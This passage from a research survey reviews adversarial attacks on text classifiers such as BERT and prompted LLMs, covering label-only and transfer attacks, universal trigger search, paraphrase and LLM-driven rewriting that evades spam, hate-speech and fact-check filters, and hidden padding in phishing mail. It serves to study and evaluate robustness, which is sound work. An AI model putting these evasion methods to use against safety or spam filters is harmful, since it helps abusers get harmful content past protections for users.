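LBA's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. On AG News, its lead over the next-best attack shrinks from 11 percentage points to about two as the query limit rises. The ranking of the older attacks also depends on the limit. On AG News, HQA-Attack changes more words than TextHoaxer with 100 queries but fewer with 300. The original genetic attack changed 3.1% of the words on IMDB in its own paper but changes 18.8% here, so it must have used far more than 1,000 queries per text in the earlier test.

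TextFooler succeeded on only 16% of the AG News texts within 100 queries and 56% within 300, even though it used the model's output probabilities. It needs about 43 queries just to rank the words in an average text, while a label-only attack can flip the label in its first few tries by changing many words at once.

Some of these successes are doubtful, however. Ten volunteers labelled 50 MR sentences altered by each attack under a limit of 100 queries. Their labels matched the originals 70.4% of the time for LBA and between 62.8% and 67.5% of the time for the other attacks. Where readers disagree with the original label, the classifier's "error" may be a correct answer.

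### Stricter limits and combined attacks

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, set much stricter limits. An attack could change at most 10% of the words, and the altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.9. Under these limits, HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.5% of AG News texts, even with 1,000 queries. The target was DistilBERT instead of BERT, but the stricter limits probably explain most of the drop from 87.7%.

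Different attacks tend to succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs several in sequence. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. Chen, Xiao and Liang used BERT and 100 MR sentences to choose three attacks from seven and order them. The sequence starts with HQA-Attack, followed by VIWHard, which uses a substitute model to find important words, and then TextHacker, which learns word importance from earlier edits. They used this sequence unchanged on other models and datasets.

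| Attack on DistilBERT, up to 1,000 queries | SST-2, success | AG News, success | Yelp, success | AG News, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapAttack | 18.7% | 15.4% | 52.0% | 5.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 36.6% | 27.3% | 63.8% | 5.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 43.8% | 32.5% | 73.9% | 6.0% |
| OASIS | 44.8% | 36.8% | 75.1% | 6.0% |

The sequence improves on HQA-Attack alone by only one to four points. The two added attacks are weak on their own against DistilBERT, with success rates of 12.2% and 9.8% on AG News, but they succeed on some texts where HQA-Attack fails.

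*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to need far fewer queries. It trains a small part of a BERT model to propose tokens that fool one particular classifier, and rewards that part for lowering the probability of the correct label, so it is a score-based attack. It was tested on SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training, the attack used 13 queries and changed 5.1% of the tokens, and a BERT classifier labeled 2.0% of the altered texts correctly.

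Those 13 queries don't include the ones RL-ATTACK made to the same BERT classifier during training. Most of the attack's success did not depend on this training, since the untrained version left BERT correct on 5.7% of the texts after 18 queries. RL-ATTACK also has no rule to keep the text grammatical, and in one example it replaces a full stop with the letter "g".

### Transfer from one model to another

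*Q-FAKER* (2025) defines a strict version of the transfer attack, in which the attacker can't query the target, trains the substitute on different data and gets only one attempt.

Maheshwary and colleagues measured how much less often an attack succeeds when it can't query the target model. They tested adversarial texts made for one network on another. A direct attack on IMDB had reduced BERT's accuracy from 90% to 1.1%, a success rate of 99%. BERT's accuracy was 80.8% on texts made to fool an LSTM and 84.6% on texts made to fool a convolutional network, which correspond to success rates of about 10% and 6%.

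Adversarial texts lose less of their effect on other models when they are made from SNLI's short sentences. SNLI texts made to fool BERT reduced the accuracy of two older networks from 86.0% to 53.0% and from 84.0% to 38.5%. In a short text, the attacker has to change a larger share of the words, and the changes are more likely to affect every model.

A label-only attack probably produces texts that transfer poorly, because it restores original words until the text is only just on the wrong side of the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary will be in a slightly different place. A text that the substitute misclassifies by a wide margin should be more likely to transfer. Consistent with this, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that GBDA made more drastic changes and transferred better when they lowered the penalty for dissimilarity.

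Their own transfer test was much more successful than that of Maheshwary and colleagues, but it queried the target model. They optimised the distribution on GPT-2, a generative model fine-tuned as a classifier, then submitted up to 1,000 texts sampled from that distribution to the target until one succeeded. The target needed to return only its predicted labels.

| Target, attacked through GPT-2 | AG News, clean → under attack | AG News, queries | IMDB, clean → under attack | IMDB, queries |
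|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1% → 8.8% | 107 | 93.0% → 8.5% | 116 |
| ALBERT | 94.7% → 7.5% | 84 | 93.8% → 13.1% | 157 |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% → 10.7% | 130 | 95.2% → 17.4% | 205 |

ALBERT is a compact version of BERT. The same distribution works against all three encoders, although none of them shares GPT-2's weights or training method. The altered AG News texts have an average similarity of 0.69 to the originals, compared with 0.82 in the white-box attack on BERT. On average, it took more than 100 attempts to find the first text that fooled BERT, so a single attempt would usually fail.

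There is little evidence on which substitute to choose. IMDB texts transferred between the two older networks with success rates of 12% and 17%, somewhat better than to or from BERT. This suggests that a substitute works better when it is similar to the target. Neither paper tested the most obvious choice, a second classifier fine-tuned from the same open encoder as the target.

### Access, queries and success

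The table uses AG News and BERT where possible. The three rows marked * come from one test with the same classifier and query limit. Rows marked † involve another dataset, another target or much stricter limits, and are not comparable with the others. The unmarked rows share a dataset and a type of model but differ in the changes they permit, so small differences between their results mean little.

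| What the attacker uses | Attack | Target and dataset | Queries per text | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | HotFlip † | Character network, AG News | gradient search | 98% | 4.2% of characters (at 50% confidence) |
| Gradients | GBDA | BERT, AG News | 100 gradient steps, then up to 100 | 97% | not reported |
| Probabilities | TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 357 | 87% | 22.0% |
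| Probabilities | TextFooler * | BERT, AG News | up to 300 | 56% | 14.4% |
| Probabilities | RL-ATTACK † | BERT, SNLI | 13, plus training | 98% | 5.1% of tokens |
| Labels | Maheshwary and colleagues | BERT, AG News | not reported | 94% | 12.2% |
| Labels | HQA-Attack * | BERT, AG News | up to 300 | 88% | 14.9% |
| Labels | LBA * | BERT, AG News | up to 300 | 88% | 12.7% |
| Labels | OASIS † | DistilBERT, AG News | up to 1,000 | 37% | 6.0% |
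| Labels and a substitute | GBDA through GPT-2 | BERT, AG News | 107 | 91% | not reported |
| A substitute only | Maheshwary and colleagues, through an LSTM † | BERT, IMDB | 0 | 10% | 2.9% |

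## Inserted phrases and rewritten sentences

An attacker can also add a phrase to a text without changing the existing words, or reword the whole text while keeping its meaning. Sometimes adding the same few words to almost any input pushes a classifier towards one label, so an attacker who has found such a phrase can reuse it without querying the target again.

### One phrase for many texts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call such a phrase a universal trigger. Let z be the label that the attacker wants, t the trigger, and t ⊕ x the text x with the trigger in front. The best trigger minimises the average loss for z over the texts of one class:

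min_t E_x [ −log p_z(t ⊕ x) ]

To make positive film reviews look negative, the search goes as follows:

1. It puts "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss at each of the three trigger positions and averages it over the batch. Call the average ḡ.
3. At each position, it uses the HotFlip estimate to list the 20 tokens w′ with the lowest (e_w′ − e_w) · ḡ. It tries them on the batch and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.
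4. It repeats this with further batches until the trigger settles.

Averaging the gradient across reviews makes the trigger universal. Suppose one replacement would change the loss on three reviews by −0.9, +0.4 and −0.1, and another by −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The first replacement works better on the first review, but the search selects the second because its average is lower (−0.4 instead of −0.2).

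Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their trigger phrases, because "awful" in front of a favourable review would change the review's meaning. Their search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the accuracy of a recurrent network with static word vectors from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut the same network's accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% for one added word and 13% for ten.

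### Triggers against contextual models

The only contextual embeddings in these experiments came from ELMo. ELMo has no fixed table of word vectors to search, so Wallace and colleagues optimised the characters of a single added word. The string "u^{b" reduced the accuracy of an ELMo-based classifier on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" had a similar effect on negative ones. One added word therefore reduced accuracy about as much as it had for the network with static vectors. BERT would be easier to search in this respect because its input vectors come from a fixed table.

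In a second test, on SNLI sentence pairs, Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers using two networks with static word vectors, then tried the triggers on an ELMo-based network not used in the search. On pairs where the first sentence entails the second, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced the ELMo-based network's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%.

The explanation lies largely in the training data. Of all the words in SNLI's second sentences, "nobody" has the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction". When Wallace and colleagues skipped the gradient search and picked words with a strong association, such as "no" and "tv", the accuracy of one of the static networks fell below 4%. Niven and Kao found the same reliance on cue words in BERT. Triggers worked much less well on contradictory pairs, where five of them lowered the ELMo-based network's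 accuracy by only 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

But "nobody" is also a doubtful trigger, because a reader may take it as negating the sentence that follows. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) tested one-word triggers on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The model's F1 score on supported claims was 0.94, and ten triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" lowered it to 0.06 on average. However, across all six possible label changes, 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". Putting "nothing" in front of a supported claim arguably makes "refutes" the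 correct label.

Atanasova and colleagues then added a second term to the search, calculated with a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are:

(e_w′ − e_w) · g + (o_w′ − o_w) · g′

Here o is a token's vector in the similarity model, and g′ is the gradient of a loss that falls as the claim with the trigger becomes more similar to the original. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation, and the F1 score on supported claims was 0.70 instead of 0.06. Most of the earlier effect on these claims probably came from changing their meaning. The drop from 0.94 to 0.70 is still substantial, and the effects of the ten triggers varied so much (±0.24) that some single words must have lowered the score far more than the average.

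### Triggers that read like English

The inserted phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot because its words are rare. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the three words occur an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A filter could look for such words.

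Song and colleagues searched for more natural triggers with a text generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. Their attack changes the random vector, not the words, and follows the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the generator. It keeps the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point, because the generator produces poor English from unusual vectors. After 256 separate searches, it ranks the phrases by

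classifier accuracy + 0.05 × (average loss per token under GPT-2)

and chooses the lowest. One result, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. A nonsense trigger of the same length reduced it to 15.5%, so the more natural wording made the attack weaker. Human raters judged 44% of the texts with these triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for nonsense triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

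These triggers, which Song and colleagues built on the LSTM, also worked on BERT. Its accuracy fell by 14 points from 92.9% on positive reviews and by 51 points from 91.2% on negative ones. The effect was much larger than Maheshwary and colleagues saw when they transferred word replacements from an LSTM to BERT on IMDB. But Song and colleagues used single sentences, so an added phrase makes up a good part of the input.

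*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, posted in May 2026) takes a simpler approach. It keeps the search of Wallace and colleagues but accepts only certain part-of-speech sequences, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalises phrases to which GPT-2 assigns a high perplexity. The trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, and phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

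These figures look stronger than the earlier ones, but Arockiaraj and colleagues dropped the ban on sentiment words. A reader could fairly call a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" mixed or negative. Such words also need little optimisation. "Bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 38%, and the best of a random sample, "pointless sooooo lifeless", reduced it to 11%. The paper does not name the type of network attacked, so it adds little to what is known about encoders.

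Atanasova and colleagues generated new sentences around their triggers. They gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 a piece of evidence and five trigger words, and it produced a claim containing at least one of the words. A separate model discarded claims that did not seem to have the intended label, and people then checked the rest. On 156 claims built from the similarity-preserving triggers, RoBERTa's macro F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.87 on the original claims. Some of the new claims are strange ("Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region"). The claims are better understood as a hard test set than as adversarial examples in the sense defined earlier, because they are not altered versions of texts that RoBERTa had classified correctly.

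### Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, change a sentence's grammar while trying to keep its content. They trained a network on over 50 million sentence pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, and the network learned to paraphrase a sentence using a given target structure.

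The attacker specifies only a template, the top two levels of the grammatical tree. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full tree, and a second writes the paraphrase. With a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier misclassified the paraphrase after labeling the original correctly.

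For each text, the attack tries ten templates and discards paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original or score below 0.7 on an automatic similarity measure. It does not use the classifier's output to guide the choice. The attack was tested on recurrent networks with static word vectors and compared with ordinary translation into Czech and back, also with ten outputs per text. SICK contains short sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

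| Dataset and method | Texts with at least one successful paraphrase | Successful paraphrases whose label people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SST, chosen structure | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST, translation only | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK, chosen structure | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK, translation only | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Changing the structure roughly doubled the number of errors on SST. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough rate of genuine adversarial examples, about 32% with a chosen structure and 14% with translation only. The paraphrases often lose content. One dropped the opening words "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review.

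### Replacement rules

Some rewordings are so slight that the same rule can apply to thousands of texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, look for such rules. They paraphrase sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back, and keep the paraphrases that flip the prediction and score highly for similarity. They then extract the part that changed, either as words or as parts of speech. For example, changing "What color" to "Which color" can become the rule "What + noun → Which + noun". They discard any rule that preserves the meaning less than 90% of the time, then select rules that together flip many predictions with little overlap. Finally, people reject the rules they consider wrong.

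The sentiment classifier was fastText, a simple model based on static word vectors. Replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4% of its correct predictions. For example, it classified "Ray Charles was legendary" as negative. Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the 16 sentiment rules that most reviewers had accepted, and fastText misclassified 12.6% of the altered texts.

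Like a trigger, a rule is universal, but it has far less effect because it may only make changes that people barely notice. Attacking sentences one at a time is more effective. The program's highest-scoring paraphrase was a valid adversarial example in 26% of cases, about the same as the 25% for people given ten attempts of their own. When people picked from the program's five best paraphrases, the rate rose to 33%.

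### Rewriting by large language models

A large language model can now paraphrase freely, follow instructions about what to change and judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. The two attacks below target prompted language models and fact-checking systems, so their success rates don't directly measure the robustness of a fine-tuned encoder.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024 that followed a written instruction to classify texts. In the more complex of the two attacks, one language model explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third uses them to rewrite the text. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the rewrite doesn't change the target's label or differs too much from the original, the first two models revise the explanation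 and instructions, for up to eight rounds. The simpler attack leaves out these two models and tells the rewriting model only whether its last attempt passed. Both attacks need only the target's label.

Before the attack, the target had correctly classified every text as spam, hateful, toxic or false. In the first four columns of success rates, the same model serves as target, rewriter and judge of similarity.

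| Texts | Llama-3, elaborate | Llama-3, simple | GPT-4o, elaborate | GPT-4o, simple | Llama-3 attacked by GPT-4o, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% | 53.1% |
| Second spam collection | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| False political statements | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

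An earlier attack that asks a language model for typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded on at most 1.2% of the same texts, so feedback from the target seems to matter a great deal. The success rate also depends on which model judges similarity. Sultana and colleagues found that many of the simple attack's successes against Llama-3 were short fragments of the original message that Llama-3 had still rated as similar. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the judging, success against Llama-3 fell on every kind of text, including a fall from 100% to 60.9% on political statements. A stricter judge probably explains much of that fall. The hate speech results are also open to doubt, because a rewrite that removes the abuse may no longer be hateful.

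The simple attack cost about $0.015 per text with GPT-4o, and the elaborate one cost $0.07. Sultana and colleagues also report that finished rewrites transferred well to classifiers not used in the attack.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, set stricter conditions. They attacked four fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and can make up to ten queries per claim. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. A rewrite counts only if it passes a similarity threshold, keeps the claim's core assertion and reads as coherent English.

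The attack succeeded on between 20% and 40% of claims against the three systems built on modern language models, and on 97% against an older system that retrieves evidence by matching words. Rewording a claim can make word matching miss the evidence before the classifier runs, so the 97% may have little to do with the classifier. On the modern systems, revising the instructions added at most about ten percentage points, and most of the successes came from rewriting alone.

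TextFooler, BAE and similar attacks reached at most 3.9% on the modern systems, but Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. These attacks need probabilities, which the targets did not return, so they ran the attacks on substitute models and transferred the altered texts to the targets. Word replacements usually transfer poorly, even between simple classifiers.

### Harmless padding in phishing mail

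The old spam trick of adding harmless words has returned with much longer passages. In May 2026, the security company Sublime Security reported phishing emails that contained large amounts of ordinary text in a font too small for people to see, according to IT Brew. One email hid an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hope that an AI-based filter will read the hidden text along with the visible message and judge the whole email harmless.

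As with invisible characters, the correct label does not change. In principle the method could work against an encoder, because the padding adds tokens that compete for attention and BERT accepts only 512 tokens, far fewer than a novel contains. But the article does not specify which types of model the targeted filters use, and a mail program can remove invisible text before it reaches a classifier.

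Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, first noticed the method about three months before his interview with IT Brew and had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work", he said, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. Sublime sells email protection and would be more likely to know about the messages it caught than about any it missed, so his account shows that phishers are trying the method but not how often it succeeds.

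## Whether adversarial texts keep their meaning

If an adversarial edit turns praise into criticism, a classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" is correct. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that such a text defeats the purpose of the attack. The attack program still counts it as a success, so the reported success rate is too high. People have to read the texts to find out by how much.

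### A replacement that reverses the verdict

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) includes ten randomly chosen attempts to fool BERT with TextFooler. In one, a reviewer praises a director who "uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots". BERT classified the original as positive with 99.1% confidence and the new version as negative with 59.2% confidence. Most readers would also take "a story pompous enough" as criticism.

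"Pompous" had passed TextFooler's checks on word similarity and sentence similarity. Each check relies on vectors from a trained model, which can also make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the possibility that some adversarial examples arise from the constraints rather than the classifier. The search makes this more likely because it tries many candidates and keeps those that pass the checks and shift the prediction. A word that reverses the sentiment is especially likely to shift it. Bad replacements may therefore make up a large share of the attack's successes even if the filter rarely errs.

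### Two sets of ratings for TextFooler

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI that TextFooler had altered. Their labels for the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the grammar score on MR fell only from 4.22 to 4.01. The altered MR sentences came from an attack on an LSTM, not on BERT.

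Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some word replacements change the correct label. For example, a sentence about a running kid in a red hat implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running."

Morris and colleagues obtained much lower ratings. For each attack and dataset, they sampled 100 successful adversarial texts and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and texts from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that a valid text should score at least 4 ("agree").

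In a separate test on MR, workers labeled 57% of TextFooler's sentences as computer-altered, compared with 19% of unaltered sentences. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original.

### Success under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits until raters agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 under a different encoder, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The last column below shows the attack's success rate with no minimum word similarity but the other new limits in place.

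| Dataset | Average rating, before → after | Success rate on BERT, before → after | Success rate without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% |

So most of TextFooler's success depended on words that are not close synonyms. Of the ten printed attempts, TextFooler succeeded in nine and the stricter attack in one. In that case, it replaced "clever bits" with "clever traits", while TextFooler had used "clever smithereens".

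A high similarity threshold also rejects good replacements, so some of the lost successes in the table may have been valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this point in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, after finding that people accepted some replacements with lower similarity scores. Success rates of 5% to 14% therefore probably underestimate how often valid attacks succeed in general.

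Hauser and colleagues also examined the effect of TextFooler comparing each new text with the previous version instead of the original. On AG News, the attack succeeded on 88.8% of texts with no sentence check, 85.0% with the usual check, and 25.0% when the check used the same threshold but compared each text with the original. On short Yelp reviews, the figures were 91.4%, 90.5% and 49.2%. The usual check therefore did almost nothing to stop small shifts in meaning from adding up.

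### An estimate from single replacements

Hauser and colleagues are best known for the stronger claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. They based this on ratings of individual word replacements. For each of four attacks, they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 replacements, each within an 11-word extract. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. With context, the average rating was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE.

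Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts contain only acceptable replacements:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful texts in which the attack replaced i words, and q is the share of replacements with an average rating of at least 5, "somewhat agree". For TextFooler in context, q was about 0.24. A text with one replacement would then have a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two a 5.8% chance, and a text with three a 1.4% chance. The estimated average over all texts was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

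The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, since people should be less willing to accept several changes at once. But it could make the estimate too low. If every replacement were good in 24% of the texts and bad in the rest, 24% of the texts would be valid however many words the attack replaced.

The estimate also counts a text as preserving its meaning only if every replacement does, so a text can fail even when its correct label stays the same. Changing "soup" to "stew" in a restaurant review changes what the customer ate, but not whether the customer was pleased. The 96% to 99% is therefore the estimated share of texts with at least one poor replacement, not the share in which the classifier's new answer was correct.

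### Judging labels and meaning separately

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked about both in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They ran nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT and showed the results to 378 people. The texts were film and customer reviews of up to 50 words. A paid crowdsourcing site supplied 200 of the participants, and most of the rest came from social and university networks.

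Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, without the other version of each. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more altered texts next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table covers the six attacks that earlier sections describe, and the "all nine" row also includes the other three.

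| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered | Judged to add grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered text) | 88.8% | | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% | 55.4% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% | 16.4% |
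| All nine | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% | 40.6% |

TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the attack scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, between the ratings "somehow" and "almost". Many of its replacements evidently changed a review's meaning without changing its label.

BAE and CLARE added the fewest grammar errors in the table but did far worse at preserving the original label. People gave the altered texts that label only 55.4% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Both attacks take replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest antonyms.

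Counting only valid adversarial texts could reverse published rankings. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Yelp, CLARE succeeded on 79.7% of texts and TextFooler on 77.0%. If the shares in the table applied there, CLARE would produce a valid adversarial text in about 44% of cases and TextFooler in about 66%. These estimates are rough because the two papers used different texts and classifiers. They also somewhat understate both attacks' success, because people disagree with the dataset's label on 11% of unaltered texts, and because an attack that rejected an invalid text might have found a valid one by searching further.

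Dyrmishi and colleagues also balanced their sample across shares of changed words, so the averages don't reflect how much of a text each attack usually changes. The share of changed words didn't affect whether people gave the right label, but a larger share made them more suspicious.

The volunteers' labels for texts from LBA and the other label-only attacks matched the original labels 63% to 70% of the time, which is within the same range.

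### Why the ratings disagree

Jin and colleagues' raters answered different questions from the later raters, which may explain why their ratings look incompatible. The table shows TextFooler's ratings for meaning on a common scale from 0 (the worst possible answer) to 1 (the best). The answer options were worded differently, so only large differences between ratings matter.

| Study | What the raters judged | Original rating | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
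|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether two sentences are similar | 0.91 out of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the highlighted changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 out of 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted change preserves the meaning of an extract | 3.47 out of 7 | 0.41 |

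The studies differ much less on labels. Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on film reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found 85.9% on film and customer reviews. Jin and colleagues tested only 100 sentences, so chance could explain much of that gap.

The word "similar" probably explains much of the difference in the ratings for meaning. Two 20-word sentences that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the verdict. Morris and colleagues warn about this effect and chose their question to avoid it. Highlighting the changes also draws attention to them, and an 11-word extract leaves out context that might have made up for a poor replacement.

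The studies also used different kinds of raters. Jin and colleagues used two university-educated volunteers who had passed a test, while Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues used crowd workers. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation to the instructions and included test pairs to catch careless answers. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten workers typically chose the same answer for a given text.

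Careless raters can't explain all the low scores, however. Random answers would pull an average towards the middle of the scale, and BAE's average of 1.85 out of 7 is close to the bottom.

### A benchmark filtered by annotators

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people's labels to build AdvGLUE, a fixed test set based on five of the GLUE tasks. They generated texts with attacks such as TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept a text only if it fooled all three, and discarded it if a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of its words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text, which entered the test set only if at least four of them gave it its original label.

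On SST-2, this process reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%, TextBugger's from 88.1% to 8.9% and BERT-Attack's from 39.8% to 4.0%. In their summary, Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a similar procedure for Tibetan, cites this figure as a reason to use human annotators.

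But the 90% includes texts that were removed for reasons other than changed meaning. Wang and colleagues report that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before any annotator saw them, because the texts did not fool the other models or had too many changed words. Of the rest, annotators disagreed too much on 30% to 40%, and another 20% to 30% had a new label. So between 30% and a little over half of the texts that people read survived.

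The four-out-of-five rule is also strict. If each annotator independently gave the original label 72% of the time, the average in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, at least four out of five would do so for only 57% of texts.

Annotators agreed more on texts with misspellings than on texts with replaced words. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Before filtering, kappa was 0.50 for SST-2 texts from TextBugger, which misspells words, and 0.20 for those from TextFooler, which replaces them. This supports the claim that readers can usually recover a misspelled word.

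The finished test set shows that valid adversarial texts exist and that encoders fail on them. On the sentiment task, accuracy fell from 93.2% on ordinary sentences to 33.0% on AdvGLUE for the large version of BERT, from 96.0% to 58.5% for RoBERTa and from 96.3% to 57.9% for DeBERTa. Wang and colleagues did not send about a third of these AdvGLUE texts to annotators, namely the handwritten tests and the sentences with harmless additions such as random web addresses. The figures don't show how often an attack succeeds, because Wang and colleagues selected texts that had fooled several models. The texts also don't have to be good English. One describes an idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where the reviewer had written "far less funny".

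Human annotation is slow and expensive, so some newer attacks use a large language model to judge whether the meaning has survived. The model can also be a faulty filter, as when Llama-3 accepted message fragments in the rewriting attacks of Sultana and colleagues. A model's judgments can replace those of annotators only if someone has compared the two on texts from the same attack, because the attack will select the cases that the model gets wrong.

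### What the attacker needs

All these studies assume that an adversarial text should keep its meaning, and some also require it to look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question the second requirement in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that researchers mix up several uses of adversarial texts, including security, evaluation and data augmentation. They think security research should use security tasks and start from real attackers' goals.

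A spammer needs the message to get through the filter and persuade a few recipients, but it doesn't matter if everyone can see that the spelling has been tampered with. In a similar example from Morris and colleagues, people who download an illegal copy of a document know that the uploader has altered it and don't care. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker, by contrast, needs correct grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news and phishing emails must convince their readers, so a text that looks odd may fail even if it fools the classifier.

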